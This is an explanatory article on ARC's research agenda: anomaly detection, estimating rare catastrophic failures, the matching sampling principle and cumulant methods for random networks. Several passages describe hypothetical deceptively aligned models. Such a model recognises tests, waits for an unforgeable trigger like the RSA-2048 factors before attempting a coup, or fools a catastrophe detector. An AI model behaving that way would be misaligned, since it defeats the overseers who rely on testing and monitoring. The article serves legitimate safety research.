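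ARC often worked on an easier problem, *safe distillation*, in which there is no dispute about what counts as an anomaly. Developers trust a slow model $T$ and train a fast model $U$ to give the same answers. The detector has to run about as fast as $U$ and flag the inputs on which $U$ would disagree with $T$. But Matolcsi doubted that having $T$ would help much. Suppose $T$ chooses chess moves by searching every possible continuation, and $U$ is a strong neural network that chooses them quickly. The two often agree, but it's hard to imagine matching parts of the network with parts of the search to explain why they agree, or to notice when $U$ plays badly on purpose.

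Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler form of anomaly detection in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained detectors to flag inputs on which a language model's internal features differed substantially from those in its training environment, and tried many combinations of features and scoring rules. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks, but none did so on all of them. The detectors compared internal features without a formal explanation of the model's behaviour, so the mixed results count against relying on such detectors but don't test ARC's version.

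In June 2026 Winer wrote that mechanistic anomaly detection would cure deceptive alignment if it worked, but that nobody had turned the hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture or found serious evidence for it. Winer couldn't begin to say how it would work and had the impression that nobody else at ARC could either. Some colleagues remained optimistic, but ARC had mostly set the idea aside for the time being. *MAD Agenda*, a research plan from outside ARC, proposes some concrete conjectures, and its author would count proving or refuting them as progress. But a precise conjecture helps with safety only if it captures the difference between a new defence and a new deception, which neither ARC nor its critics have managed to state.

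### Estimating the probability of rare failures

Rare failures gave ARC a target that is easier to define. As Xu (2024) noted in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, "diamond" is an informal concept, whereas the probability that a given program outputs a 1 is a mathematical quantity. Wu (2024), in *Low probability estimation in language models*, defined the task for a model $M$, a distribution $D$ of inputs and a yes-or-no property $C$ of the model's outputs. *Low probability estimation* means efficiently estimating

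$$P_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x)) = 1\big]$$

even when the probability is too small for random sampling to detect.

If developers run a model 10,000 times and see no failures, they can't tell whether it fails once in 100,000 runs or once in a trillion. At a billion requests a day, one in 100,000 means 10,000 failures a day, and one in a trillion means about one every three years. Developers usually try to reduce rare failures with *adversarial training*. A team searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and then trains the model on them, but this can't correct failures the team never finds.

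Xu argued that estimating how often a model would behave catastrophically could reveal deceptive alignment even if every test looked fine. A deceptive model may recognise almost every test, but it will probably mistake one for a real opportunity now and then. Even if this happens once in a trillion tests, an honest model should behave catastrophically far less often, because a catastrophic plan is complicated and very unlikely to arise by accident. The estimate wouldn't have to be accurate, as long as it was clearly higher for the deceptive model.

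In this plan $C$ is a *catastrophe detector*, a program that outputs 1 if the model's output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. Developers might build it from a weaker AI system that they trust, and let that system take extra time, question the model and run experiments. Checking every output after release would be too expensive, so they would use the detector during training. Neyman described the scheme in *Competing with sampling* (2025). One process adjusts the inputs to make catastrophes more likely while another adjusts the model to make them less likely:

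$$\min_M \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x))\big].$$

Sampling is too slow to calculate this average when catastrophes are rare, and ARC hopes that knowledge of the model's structure will help. Suppose the detector outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold, that each holds for one input in a million, and that the structure of the model and the inputs shows them to be independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

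$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

Finding this out directly would take about $10^{18}$ random samples. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about a million samples each, or 3 million in total. This gives only a rough order of magnitude, because a million samples would contain about one case of each condition.

This shortcut depends on the three conditions being independent. If the other two held whenever the first did, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Someone therefore has to find any such relation before the estimate is useful.

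### Objections to estimating rare failures

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda: Low Probability Estimation* (2025), Matolcsi pointed out that the relation between a prompt's properties may not be in the model at all. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability that a prompt has all three is $(2/10{,}000)^3$, or 8 in a trillion. But people who write unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones, and the model's weights need not contain any trace of that tendency.

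ARC replied that an estimate need only account for what the model itself "knows", since a model can't plan around a correlation it hasn't learned. Matolcsi considered this reasonable, but said it would make the estimates of little use for predicting ordinary misbehaviour, because a model usually doesn't know how often something will trigger that misbehaviour. After a year at ARC, Matolcsi still couldn't explain what "knows" meant here. If it refers to the probability a scheming model assigns to getting a chance to carry out its plan, then extracting that probability is the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

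Developers could also train the model to lower the estimates, whether or not they are realistic. Matolcsi was more hopeful about this and thought much simpler methods than ARC's might be useful for it. But someone would have to describe whole distributions of realistic inputs on which the model might misbehave, without being able to point to a single example. The estimates would also have to be very reliable, because training might otherwise lower the estimate without lowering the risk.

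A deceptive model could also wait for a signal that nobody can produce in advance. Christiano's example is the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor, though anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying. A model might behave well until it sees the factors and then attempt a coup. Any distribution developers could write down would give the right factors an astronomically small probability, so the danger would add almost nothing to the estimate, and training would do almost nothing to reduce the danger. Neyman accepts that the scheme would need distributions that nobody can feasibly sample from. Matolcsi knew of no proposed way to handle such distributions.

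Matolcsi worried most that the estimates may be impossible to make. One such estimate is the probability that ChatGPT, prompted with ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words and ends with a threat to kill the user. A story can reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that Matolcsi saw no hope of estimating their total probability. The early results gave little reason to think otherwise, since ARC's method for small language models outperformed plain sampling but not searching for inputs that trigger the rare output.

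The detector itself is another weak point. If a deceptive model knows of a catastrophic action that the detector has no chance of recognising, the estimate can be close to zero while the danger is real. Neyman's remedy is to add an anomaly detector $A$, which outputs 1 if an output passes the catastrophe detector for an unusual reason. Developers would then train the model to lower

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\max\{C(M(x)),\,A(x)\}\big].$$

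So the problem of defining a usual reason returns as soon as the model can fool the detector.

### The plan in 2026

Winer describes the process that ARC now hopes to develop. Developers would watch a model's training, detect structure as it forms in the weights, and turn that structure into an explanation. An estimator would use the explanation and a description of the inputs to calculate a quantity such as the probability of catastrophe, and the developers would train the model to lower that quantity. The process needs four ingredients and would benefit from a fifth.

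| Ingredient | Purpose | State in June 2026, according to Winer |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators | Deduce properties of a model's behaviour from its weights | Working algorithms for some simple cases |
| Tools for finding structure | Turn what the model learns into an explanation | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
| A treatment of real-world inputs | Handle inputs that developers know only through examples | Very little concrete work |
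| Something to align to | Give each output a score for how good it is | The most neglected part of the plan |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection (optional) | Check that outputs look good for the right reasons | Mostly on the back burner |

The score in the fourth row again raises the problem of the tampered camera. Winer would like an AI that helps users according to their current preferences and defers to their later judgement on hard questions. Training would then have to distinguish making the world better from persuading the user that it is better.

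ARC has shifted its emphasis in stages from latent knowledge to rare failures. Hilton (2024), in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, still gave the two similar weight. By 2025, Neyman's plan was mainly about estimating the probability of catastrophe, with anomaly detection in a footnote. Neyman welcomed the change because ARC had lacked a benchmark for judging whether an estimate was good enough, and could now compare its methods with random sampling. The change made progress easier to measure, but partly by assuming a catastrophe detector and putting off the question of how to build a reliable one.

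Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, recommended Matolcsi's posts to readers wanting to understand the objections. Commenting on the first post, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda: Finding explanations* (2025), Hilton listed false alarms in anomaly detection and tiny probabilities that get lost in noise among the most worrying objections. Hilton's own case for the research depends less on either application. Hilton expected people to find some important use for a formal theory of heuristic arguments if ARC could develop one and apply it convincingly to neural networks.

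In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the aim more broadly as explaining why a model behaves as it does in training, using the explanation to predict its behaviour in new situations, and using those predictions to define a better loss. He still believes that explanations could help define a loss in terms of the causes of good results, as in the diamond example, but ARC has spent little time on this recently because finding any explanations at all is probably the harder part. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

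## Whether deductive estimates can match random sampling

ARC's plans all assume that a deductive estimate can be at least as good as the one developers get by running the model. This is a demanding standard. Random sampling works on any program, whether or not anyone understands it, and its typical error after $N$ runs is $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, however complicated the program is. A single missed relation can make a deductive estimate badly wrong, as happened with the estimate for consecutive primes.

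### Sampling as a benchmark

ARC's earlier tests for its estimators were coherence and agreement with trusted arguments, neither of which specified how accurate an estimate had to be. Random sampling is a definite standard, because researchers can check by experiment or proof whether a method beats it. It also applies directly to quantities ARC cares about, such as a model's probability of causing a catastrophe. Neyman credited the new goal with most of ARC's progress in 2025, which was the fastest Neyman had seen since first interning there in 2022.

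ARC calls its conjecture the *matching sampling principle*. Let $M$ be an architecture, a general design for a program, such as a neural network with a certain number of layers. Let θ be the weights, so that $M_\theta(x)$ is the output on an $n$-bit input $x$. The goal is to estimate the average output over random inputs. This also covers realistic inputs, such as pictures of animals, because $M$ can include a generator that produces them from random bits.

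The first version of the principle says that every architecture has an estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$, and that every choice of θ has an explanation π of about the same length as θ or shorter, such that two bounds hold for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$:

$$\text{run time} \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\text{Time}(M_\theta)\right),$$

$$\Big(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\Big)^2 \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)].$$

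The $O$ means "up to a constant factor". Both bounds describe what sampling achieves with $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs. If ε is 0.01, for example, the estimator may take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and its error must be no larger than the typical error of averaging 10,000 outputs. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined.

This version has a loophole, because π can contain the answer. The average output is one number, which easily fits within the length limit, so the estimator could copy it from π without using any information about the network's structure.

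ARC's repair gives the network a second input $c$, called the context. For a language model, $c$ might be the first half of a prompt and $x$ the second half. Someone fixes π, and only then draws $c$ at random and asks for the average output over $x$. The error bound becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

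If $c$ has 100 bits, a table of answers would need about $10^{30}$ entries, far too many for π, so an explanation that helps with most contexts has to describe something about how the network works. The bound applies to the average over contexts because some contexts may be impossibly hard. For example, an architecture could treat $c$ as a program and run it on $x$. Since π can't depend on $c$, a bound on every context would require the estimator to analyze the worst possible program without an explanation specific to it.

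The principle does not require the estimator to check that π is true. Suppose each choice of θ produces a completely random function, and someone has picked the θ whose average output is furthest from even. No structure accounts for the imbalance, so π can only be a bare statement of it. Neyman accepts such a π because it reflects how θ was chosen. If explanations had to be checkable, the estimator would have to run longer by a factor of the length of θ, which Neyman doesn't expect to be practical.

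The principle also implies only that a good explanation exists, although ARC has another version in which an algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains.

In one special case, $M$ is a universal computer that treats θ as a program and runs it for at most a million steps. The principle then implies that a single estimator can handle every such program, given the right explanation. This would settle the question for every other architecture too, because one can write any architecture as a program. Neyman also considers programs drawn at random, for which the estimator gets no explanation. It would still have to approach the right answer for every program as it got more time to run, so it would probably need to search for structure itself.

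### Why ARC expects the principle to hold

Suppose a circuit takes 100 input bits and outputs 1 on 49 per cent of inputs, but a simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 50 per cent. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the difference. If the circuit's $2^{100}$ outputs were like separate coin flips, chance would almost never move the average by more than a few parts in $10^{15}$, so the one-point difference must have a cause.

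The cause might be that different parts of the circuit share an input, as in the three-input circuit for which the simplest estimate was nearly twice the true value. The estimator can use an explanation that includes this fact to correct its answer without running the circuit.

Alternatively, the output might depend only on the first ten bits, and the circuit might happen to output 1 for 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. Here π says that only ten bits matter, and the estimator has to run the circuit on those combinations itself. If it runs out of time, it counts the remaining combinations as half ones and half zeros. The typical errors are as follows, if the 1,024 outputs are like coin flips:

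| Runs of the circuit | Random sampling | Estimator that knows only ten bits matter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 percentage points | 1.5 percentage points |
| 512 | 2.2 percentage points | 1.1 percentage points |
| 1,024 | 1.6 percentage points | 0 |

With 512 runs the estimator does better, but not dramatically, because half of the outputs are still unknown and can't be predicted from the circuit. Neyman expects that for many problems there is a range of computing budgets in which deduction helps little, which is why the principle is only that deductive estimates can match sampling.

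ARC hopes that a method that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. This is plausible but doesn't follow from the principle, because an estimator could meet both bounds exactly and still be no help with a one-in-a-trillion failure.

Deductive estimates also face a stronger competitor than plain sampling. *Importance sampling* draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare event more common, then reweights the results to correct for the change. In the 2025 talk *Low Probability Estimation*, Hilton described tests on language models with one to four layers and roughly a million weights. Each method had a computing budget of about 100,000 runs and had to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Two kinds of importance sampling did best, ahead of ARC's method based on the models' internal numbers,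 which beat plain sampling.

In its most general form, the principle would nearly cover these better methods too. If one treats an importance sampler as the program $M$ and its random draws as the input $x$, a mechanistic estimator would have to match one run of the sampler in the same time. The reasoning is that deduction can also use any structure a clever sampler uses. So far this is only an argument about what the conjecture implies, and in Hilton's experiments the clever samplers did better.

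### What "mechanistic" means

Random sampling meets the time and error bounds on average, so the principle would be trivial if it allowed any method. But it requires a "mechanistic" estimator, by which Neyman means, roughly, one that deduces its answer from the program's structure.

Suppose a simple argument puts the average output at 0 and says nothing else about the program. The estimator then runs the program on 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would return 1. A mechanistic estimator should return

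$$\frac{100}{2^n},$$

because each run changes only its own term of the average, as in the earlier example of 1,000 sevens. If the program always outputs 1, sampling is exactly right and the mechanistic estimate is almost as wrong as it could be. ARC's answer is that such a program must have a short explanation for always outputting 1, and that the estimator should return 1 only after receiving it. If even one such program had no short explanation, this defence would fail.

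Winer gives an example in which the cautious estimate does better. The *Liouville function* λ(i) depends on how many prime factors $i$ has, with repeats counted. It equals +1 when that count is even and −1 when it is odd. For instance, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the whole numbers up to $2^{30}$, about a billion. After calculating λ at $m$ of these numbers, the two methods return

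$$\text{sampling: } \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\ \text{checked}}\lambda(i), \qquad \text{mechanistic: } \frac{1}{2^{30}}\sum_{i\ \text{checked}}\lambda(i).$$

The mechanistic method is based on the assumption that λ is +1 about half the time and that its values at different numbers are uncorrelated, so calculating one value changes one term of the average and leaves the other guesses at zero. Suppose 510 of 1,000 checked values are +1 and 490 are −1. Sampling gives an estimate of 0.02, while the mechanistic estimate is about 0.00000002. If λ behaves like coin flips, the mechanistic estimate is far closer, because the average of a billion flips, counted as +1 or −1, is typically about 0.00003 from zero.

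Winer concedes that such an estimator could perform terribly if its assumptions were false. In June 2026 mathematicians could prove that λ is +1 about half the time, but they couldn't prove the assumption about correlations, which Winer said would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge released a proof of that hypothesis on 20 November 2026, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. The hypothesis implies that the sum of λ up to $N$ grows barely faster than $\sqrt{N}$, much as a sum of coin flips would. This is weaker than full independence, but it is enough to show that the average over all the numbers is tiny. ARC's position didn't depend on a proof, because ARC claims only that if the assumption had been false, someone could have given the estimator a heuristic argument that corrected it.

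The example also shows that a mechanistic method may use randomness. Neyman suggests a rule of thumb, though not an entirely correct one, that a deductive method avoids random sampling. But Winer's estimator can choose its $m$ numbers at random and remain mechanistic, because its estimate doesn't rely on them being representative of the rest.

According to Winer, ARC usually defines "mechanistic" as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, "for any object". The last three words rule out indirect forms of sampling. For example, a method might deduce a description of a network's fourth layer, draw 100 samples from that description, find that two later neurons are correlated, and assume that the correlation holds generally. This breaks the rule even though the method never sampled the network's actual inputs.

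Winer also associates the word "mechanistic" with breaking a system into pieces that can't jointly mislead the person studying it. Looking at one neuron at a time would not be enough, because deception depends on how neurons interact, so a network can be deceptively aligned even though no single neuron can. The pieces must therefore be both simple and independent of each other. Many of ARC's algorithms build their estimates from terms that appear uncorrelated, though Winer suspects this property is much weaker than being mechanistic.

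Neyman says that ARC's researchers have strong enough opinions about which methods are mechanistic for the principle to guide their work. This may be true, since they can inspect an algorithm and see whether it extrapolates from samples. But an outsider can't prove or refute a conjecture whose main condition depends on ARC's judgement. If someone showed that every method of a certain kind performs worse than sampling, ARC could reply that a mechanistic method need not be of that kind. Hilton said in his talk that the principle might provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, but it can't do so at present because it relies on the same idea without defining it.

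### Half-spaces, logical formulas and permanents

ARC's clearest successes concern random structures. Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, study quantities that are averages of a product of simple factors:

$$M(c,x) \;=\; F(c_1,x)\,F(c_2,x)\cdots F(c_k,x).$$

Each $c_i$ is random but known to the estimator, which has to average the product over $x$.

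In the first problem that ARC solved this way, each $c_i$ is a random direction in $n$-dimensional space, and the factor is 1 if $x$ lies in the *half-space* on the side $c_i$ points toward and 0 otherwise. The average is the probability that a random $x$ lies in all $k$ half-spaces, which is also the probability that all $k$ neurons in a one-layer network are active.

The presumption of independence gives the estimate $(1/2)^k$. ARC's method improves on this by approximating the product with a polynomial. It multiplies in one factor at a time, each time replacing the result with the closest polynomial of some low degree $d$ to keep the calculation manageable. Researchers call this pattern *deduction–projection* because it alternates an exact step with a simplifying one.

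Two half-planes whose directions are 60 degrees apart show how this works. They overlap in a wedge of 120 degrees, so the true probability is 1/3. Independence gives 1/4. The best approximation of degree 1 to the first factor, for $x$ on the unit circle, is

$$\frac12 + \frac{2}{\pi}\,(c_1\cdot x),$$

where $c_1 \cdot x$ measures how closely $x$ points in the direction $c_1$. Multiplying this by the second factor and averaging exactly gives $\tfrac14 + \tfrac{1}{\pi^2}$, or about 35.1 per cent. A polynomial of degree 3 brings the estimate to 32.9 per cent. Nobody had to draw any random points.

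A polynomial of degree $d$ in $n$ variables has roughly $n^d$ coefficients, so the method uses the largest $d$ for which $n^d \le 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 1,000 variables and the computing time of a million runs, $d$ is 2. Finding the best polynomial by ordinary regression would take time proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$, which is far too slow to compete with sampling. ARC reduced the time to about $1/\varepsilon^2$ by writing the polynomials in terms of *Hermite polynomials*, a standard set of polynomials that are uncorrelated with each other when the inputs follow a bell curve.

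The simplification does little harm if it discards only what the remaining factors are unlikely to depend on. Let $g$ be the product so far, $f$ the product of the factors still to come, and δ the part of $g$ that the method discards. The average squared error this causes is

$$\mathbb{E}_f\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_x[f(x)\,\delta(x)]\big)^2\Big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\big[\delta(x)\,K(x,x')\,\delta(x')\big], \qquad K(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_f[f(x)f(x')].$$

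The estimator can work out $K$ from the distribution that $f$ comes from, without multiplying out $f$. Linear algebra then separates $g$ into patterns, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly a typical $f$ responds to it. The method keeps the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, and the largest discarded eigenvalue limits the error.

The same approach estimates how many ways there are to satisfy a random *k-CNF formula*, a list of conditions that each require at least one of $k$ variables to have a particular value, as in "$a$ is true or $b$ is false or $c$ is true". When $k$ is 3, a random assignment meets each condition with probability 7/8. If two conditions have no variables in common, it meets both with probability 49/64, or 76.6 per cent. If they share one variable, the probability is 78.1 per cent when both specify the same value for it and 75 per cent when they specify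 opposite values. A long formula has many such relations, and the algorithm has to track the ones that matter most.

In 2025 Neyman listed permanents of tables whose entries are randomly +1 or −1 among the problems ARC had solved, but matching sampling on them turned out to be trivial. All the products in the sum are uncorrelated, as the values of λ are presumed to be. For a 10-by-10 table, the average of the 3,628,800 products is typically about 0.0005 in size. Guessing zero is therefore more accurate than averaging a thousand randomly chosen products, which leaves an error of about 0.03. The problem is harder when the entries are 0 or 1, because products that share entries are then correlated. Hilton and colleagues say that their methods roughly match or outperform sampling on the other problems, up to logarithmic factors, but are "further behind" on this one.

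These results show that deduction can compete with sampling on nontrivial problems. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) extends this to neural networks with random weights, and reports estimates that are better than sampling and don't require running the network. But all of these problems lack the learned weights θ that an explanation is supposed to describe. They test whether an estimator can handle unstructured randomness, but don't test whether good explanations exist for structured programs.

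The methods also rely on symmetry. ARC could solve the half-space problem because every direction was equally likely. In 2025 it had no general solution for directions drawn from an arbitrary bell curve or chosen by a learning algorithm. One of Winer's methods is somewhat less restrictive, because it allows certain coefficients of each factor to have any size as long as their signs are random.

### A stronger conjecture and its counterexample

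ARC also tried to prove that mechanistic estimators can always do slightly better than sampling. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reported that this is not always possible.

The idea was to add up an estimator's squared errors as its computing time grows. If $e_t$ is the average squared error after the time that $t$ runs would take, the *cumulative squared error* is $e_1 + e_2 + e_3 + \cdots$. For random sampling, this is

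$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \cdots\right),$$

which reaches about $14\sigma^2$ after a million runs and $21\sigma^2$ after a billion, and never stops growing. For the sum to stay finite, the error has to shrink a little faster than $1/t$, for example like $1/(t \ln^2 t)$. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always achieves this, which amounts to a logarithmic speedup over sampling.

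The main attraction was that finite cumulative squared error has an exact definition and "mechanistic" doesn't. If every problem had a mechanistic estimator with this property, researchers might have been able to find mechanistic estimators just by searching for the property. AI systems are much better at searching for something when it has a formal definition.

Hilton and colleagues found estimators with the speedup for three problems. The first is the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random k-CNF formula. The second is the value of a contraction of random tensors. Tensors are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions, and a contraction multiplies their entries and sums over shared dimensions, as matrix multiplication does. The third is the covariance of the output of a chain of linear operations, which is like a neural network without the fixed function between layers. This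 last result is the most notable because it holds for any choice of operations, not only random ones.

In a collaboration between OpenAI and ARC, an internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample to the general conjecture and a disproof. ARC checked the counterexample in Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs. The researchers had worked on the conjecture for about six months and were about to publish, so they released their paper in roughly its original form alongside the counterexample.

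They published only a short summary of the construction, which GPT-6 Astra wrote. The construction sends each input along a path through many layers of random maps, each of which takes one state to another. Separate paths tend to merge. A program can therefore store some paths in advance, follow a new path until it meets a stored one, and jump ahead, which lets it approximate the output with little computation. The rest of the construction encodes the maps so that a program can look up many of their values at once, also with little computation.

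The disproof applies only to a version of the conjecture that counts how often an estimator looks up values of a random function, not how long it computes. Extending it to computing time may require an unproved assumption that certain problems are hard. Hilton and colleagues still consider the main conjecture "very likely false" because they think the counterexample reveals a fundamental obstacle, not just a problem with the wording.

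They consider the result only slight evidence against the matching sampling principle. This is logically reasonable, since the principle requires an estimator to equal sampling, and the counterexample rules out only a guaranteed improvement on sampling. But it does remove one possible way to prove the principle, which was to build every estimate by identifying independent contributions to the answer.

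The search for a formal substitute faces bigger problems. The counterexample shows that some problems have no estimator with finite cumulative squared error, so searching for one can't always succeed. Having this property also doesn't guarantee that an estimator is mechanistic. *Quasi-Monte Carlo* methods replace random inputs with evenly spread ones and often beat random sampling in the same way, but they still assume that the inputs between the chosen points behave like the chosen points. Many of ARC's mechanistic estimators have the property, and ARC still sometimes sets it as a target for AI systems. But a person has to judge whether each new estimator that meets the target is mechanistic.

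## Estimating the output of random networks without running them

Before training, a neural network's weights are random numbers with no learned structure. ARC's strongest result on neural networks is about these untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of particular random networks without running them on any input. On wide networks, their method is more accurate than random sampling for the same amount of arithmetic.

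The networks are MLPs with $L$ hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and *width* $n$, meaning that each layer has $n$ neurons. The fixed function is *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values with zero. Each weight is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance $2/n$, a standard choice at the start of training. On average, ReLU halves the mean square of its inputs. The factor of 2 in the variance makes up for this, so signals stay roughly the same size from layer to layer. The input is $n$ independent *standard normal* numbers, which are drawn from the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

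Wu and colleagues fix the weights of one network and average its output over inputs, so the answer differs from one network to the next. Most research on wide random networks instead fixes the input and averages over all possible weights. That average is no help here, since outputs are as likely to be negative as positive across all networks and so average to zero.

### Cumulants

Their method is a form of *cumulant propagation*, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022 for circuits made of additions and multiplications. It carries a statistical summary of all the inputs through the network, one layer at a time.

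The summary consists of *cumulants*. For a single quantity, the first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth measures how heavy its tails are. A bell curve has no cumulants beyond the second, so the higher ones describe how a distribution departs from a bell curve. Several quantities can also have joint cumulants. The joint cumulant $\kappa[X,Y]$ is the covariance, and $\kappa[X,Y,Z]$ is the part of a three-way relation that the pairs don't account for. The formal definition writes the average of a product as a sum over all the ways of dividing its factors into groups:

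$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[XY] &= \kappa[X]\kappa[Y] + \kappa[X,Y],\\ \mathbb{E}[XYZ] &= \kappa[X]\kappa[Y]\kappa[Z] + \kappa[X,Y]\kappa[Z] + \kappa[X,Z]\kappa[Y] + \kappa[Y,Z]\kappa[X] + \kappa[X,Y,Z].\end{aligned}$$

If one quantity is independent of the others, every joint cumulant that includes it is zero. Setting an unknown joint cumulant to zero is therefore a version of the presumption of independence. For example, suppose three bits are each 1 half the time and each pair has covariance 1/8. Setting their third joint cumulant to zero gives a default estimate of $\tfrac18 + 3 \times \tfrac18 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac{5}{16}$ for the probability that all three are 1.

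A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 second-order cumulants, about 17 million third-order ones and over 4 billion fourth-order ones. The algorithm therefore tracks cumulants up to a maximum order $K$ and treats nearly all higher-order ones as zero.

### The two alternating steps

At each weight matrix $W$, the algorithm updates the cumulants exactly. A joint cumulant of weighted sums is the corresponding weighted sum of joint cumulants, so if μ is the list of means and Σ the table of covariances,

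$$\mu \;\to\; W\mu, \qquad \Sigma \;\to\; W\Sigma W^{\top}.$$

Third-order cumulants change in the same way, with three copies of $W$.

At each activation function φ, which here is ReLU, the algorithm has to approximate. It writes φ as a sum of Hermite polynomials $\text{He}_k$, which ARC also used for half-spaces. The first few are $1$, $t$ and $t^2 - 1$. For a neuron whose input $z$ has mean μ and standard deviation σ,

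$$\phi(z) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k!}\,\hat\phi_k\,\sigma^k\,\text{He}_k\!\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\hat\phi_k$ is the average of φ's $k$th derivative under that bell curve. For a standard normal input, the first three terms give

$$\text{ReLU}(z) \;\approx\; 0.399 + 0.5\,z + 0.199\,(z^2 - 1).$$

At $z = 2$ this gives 1.997 and at $z = -1$ it gives −0.101, compared with true values of 2 and 0.

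These coefficients determine how the activation function changes covariances. If two inputs $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ jointly follow a bell curve, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is $c$, then

$$\text{Cov}\big[\text{ReLU}(Z_1),\text{ReLU}(Z_2)\big] \;=\; \frac{c}{4} + \frac{c^2}{4\pi} + \frac{c^4}{48\pi} + \cdots$$

A more general formula includes terms for third and higher cumulants, one for each way of linking the neurons. The algorithm keeps the terms that matter most for its chosen $K$. After the last layer, it returns the means.

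### A network with two hidden units

A very small network shows what each cumulant contributes. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be standard normal inputs, and let

$$z_1 = 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1, \qquad \text{output} = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(z_1) - \text{ReLU}(z_2)\big).$$

Both $z_1$ and $z_2$ have variance 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and their covariance is 0.6. Each hidden unit therefore has mean $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$ and mean square 1/2, so its variance is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{2\pi} \approx 0.341$. The difference between the units has mean 0 and variance $0.682 - 2C$, where $C$ is their covariance. If the difference follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the average output is $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$.

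Treating the two units as independent sets $C$ to zero and gives an estimate of 0.329. The leading term of the covariance formula gives $C = 0.6/4 = 0.15$ and lowers the estimate to 0.246. The full formula gives $C \approx 0.180$ and an estimate of 0.227. The true average is exactly $1/\sqrt{10\pi}$, or about 0.178.

The remaining gap comes from the shape of the distribution. For about 35 per cent of inputs, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are both negative, so both hidden units are zero and so is their difference. This creates a spike at zero that a bell curve doesn't have. The difference is symmetric around zero, so its third cumulant is zero and provides no correction. Its fourth cumulant is about 0.221, and a standard correction for it lowers the estimate to 0.206.

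| What the estimate tracks | Estimate | Error | Random runs with the same typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means and variances only | 0.329 | 0.151 | 6 |
| Leading term of the covariance | 0.246 | 0.068 | 28 |
| Full covariance | 0.227 | 0.048 | 56 |
| Covariance and fourth cumulant | 0.206 | 0.028 | 165 |

The method is poorly suited to such a narrow network. In a wide network, each neuron sums hundreds of weakly correlated numbers, so its input is much closer to a bell curve and needs less correction from the higher cumulants.

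### What the 2022 version lacked

The overall algorithm dates from 2022, but Hilton says that several new details are essential to its accuracy, and that ARC discovered them only because it was trying to outperform random sampling.

In a wide random network, the leading term of the covariance formula, $c/4$, is accurate for two different neurons but not for a neuron's covariance with itself. Two different neurons in a network of width $n$ typically have a covariance of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. At width 256 this is 1/16, and the leading term is within about 2 per cent of the full answer. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, so $c$ is 1. The leading term then gives 0.25 for the variance after ReLU instead of 0.341, and this error doesn't shrink as the network gets wider.

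Wu and colleagues solve this with *power cumulants*, the cumulants of powers of a neuron's output. To find a variance, for example, the algorithm calculates the average of $\text{ReLU}(z)^2$ directly, using a one-variable integral that has an exact answer if $z$ follows a bell curve. The algorithm still uses the approximate series for pairs of different neurons, where the series works well.

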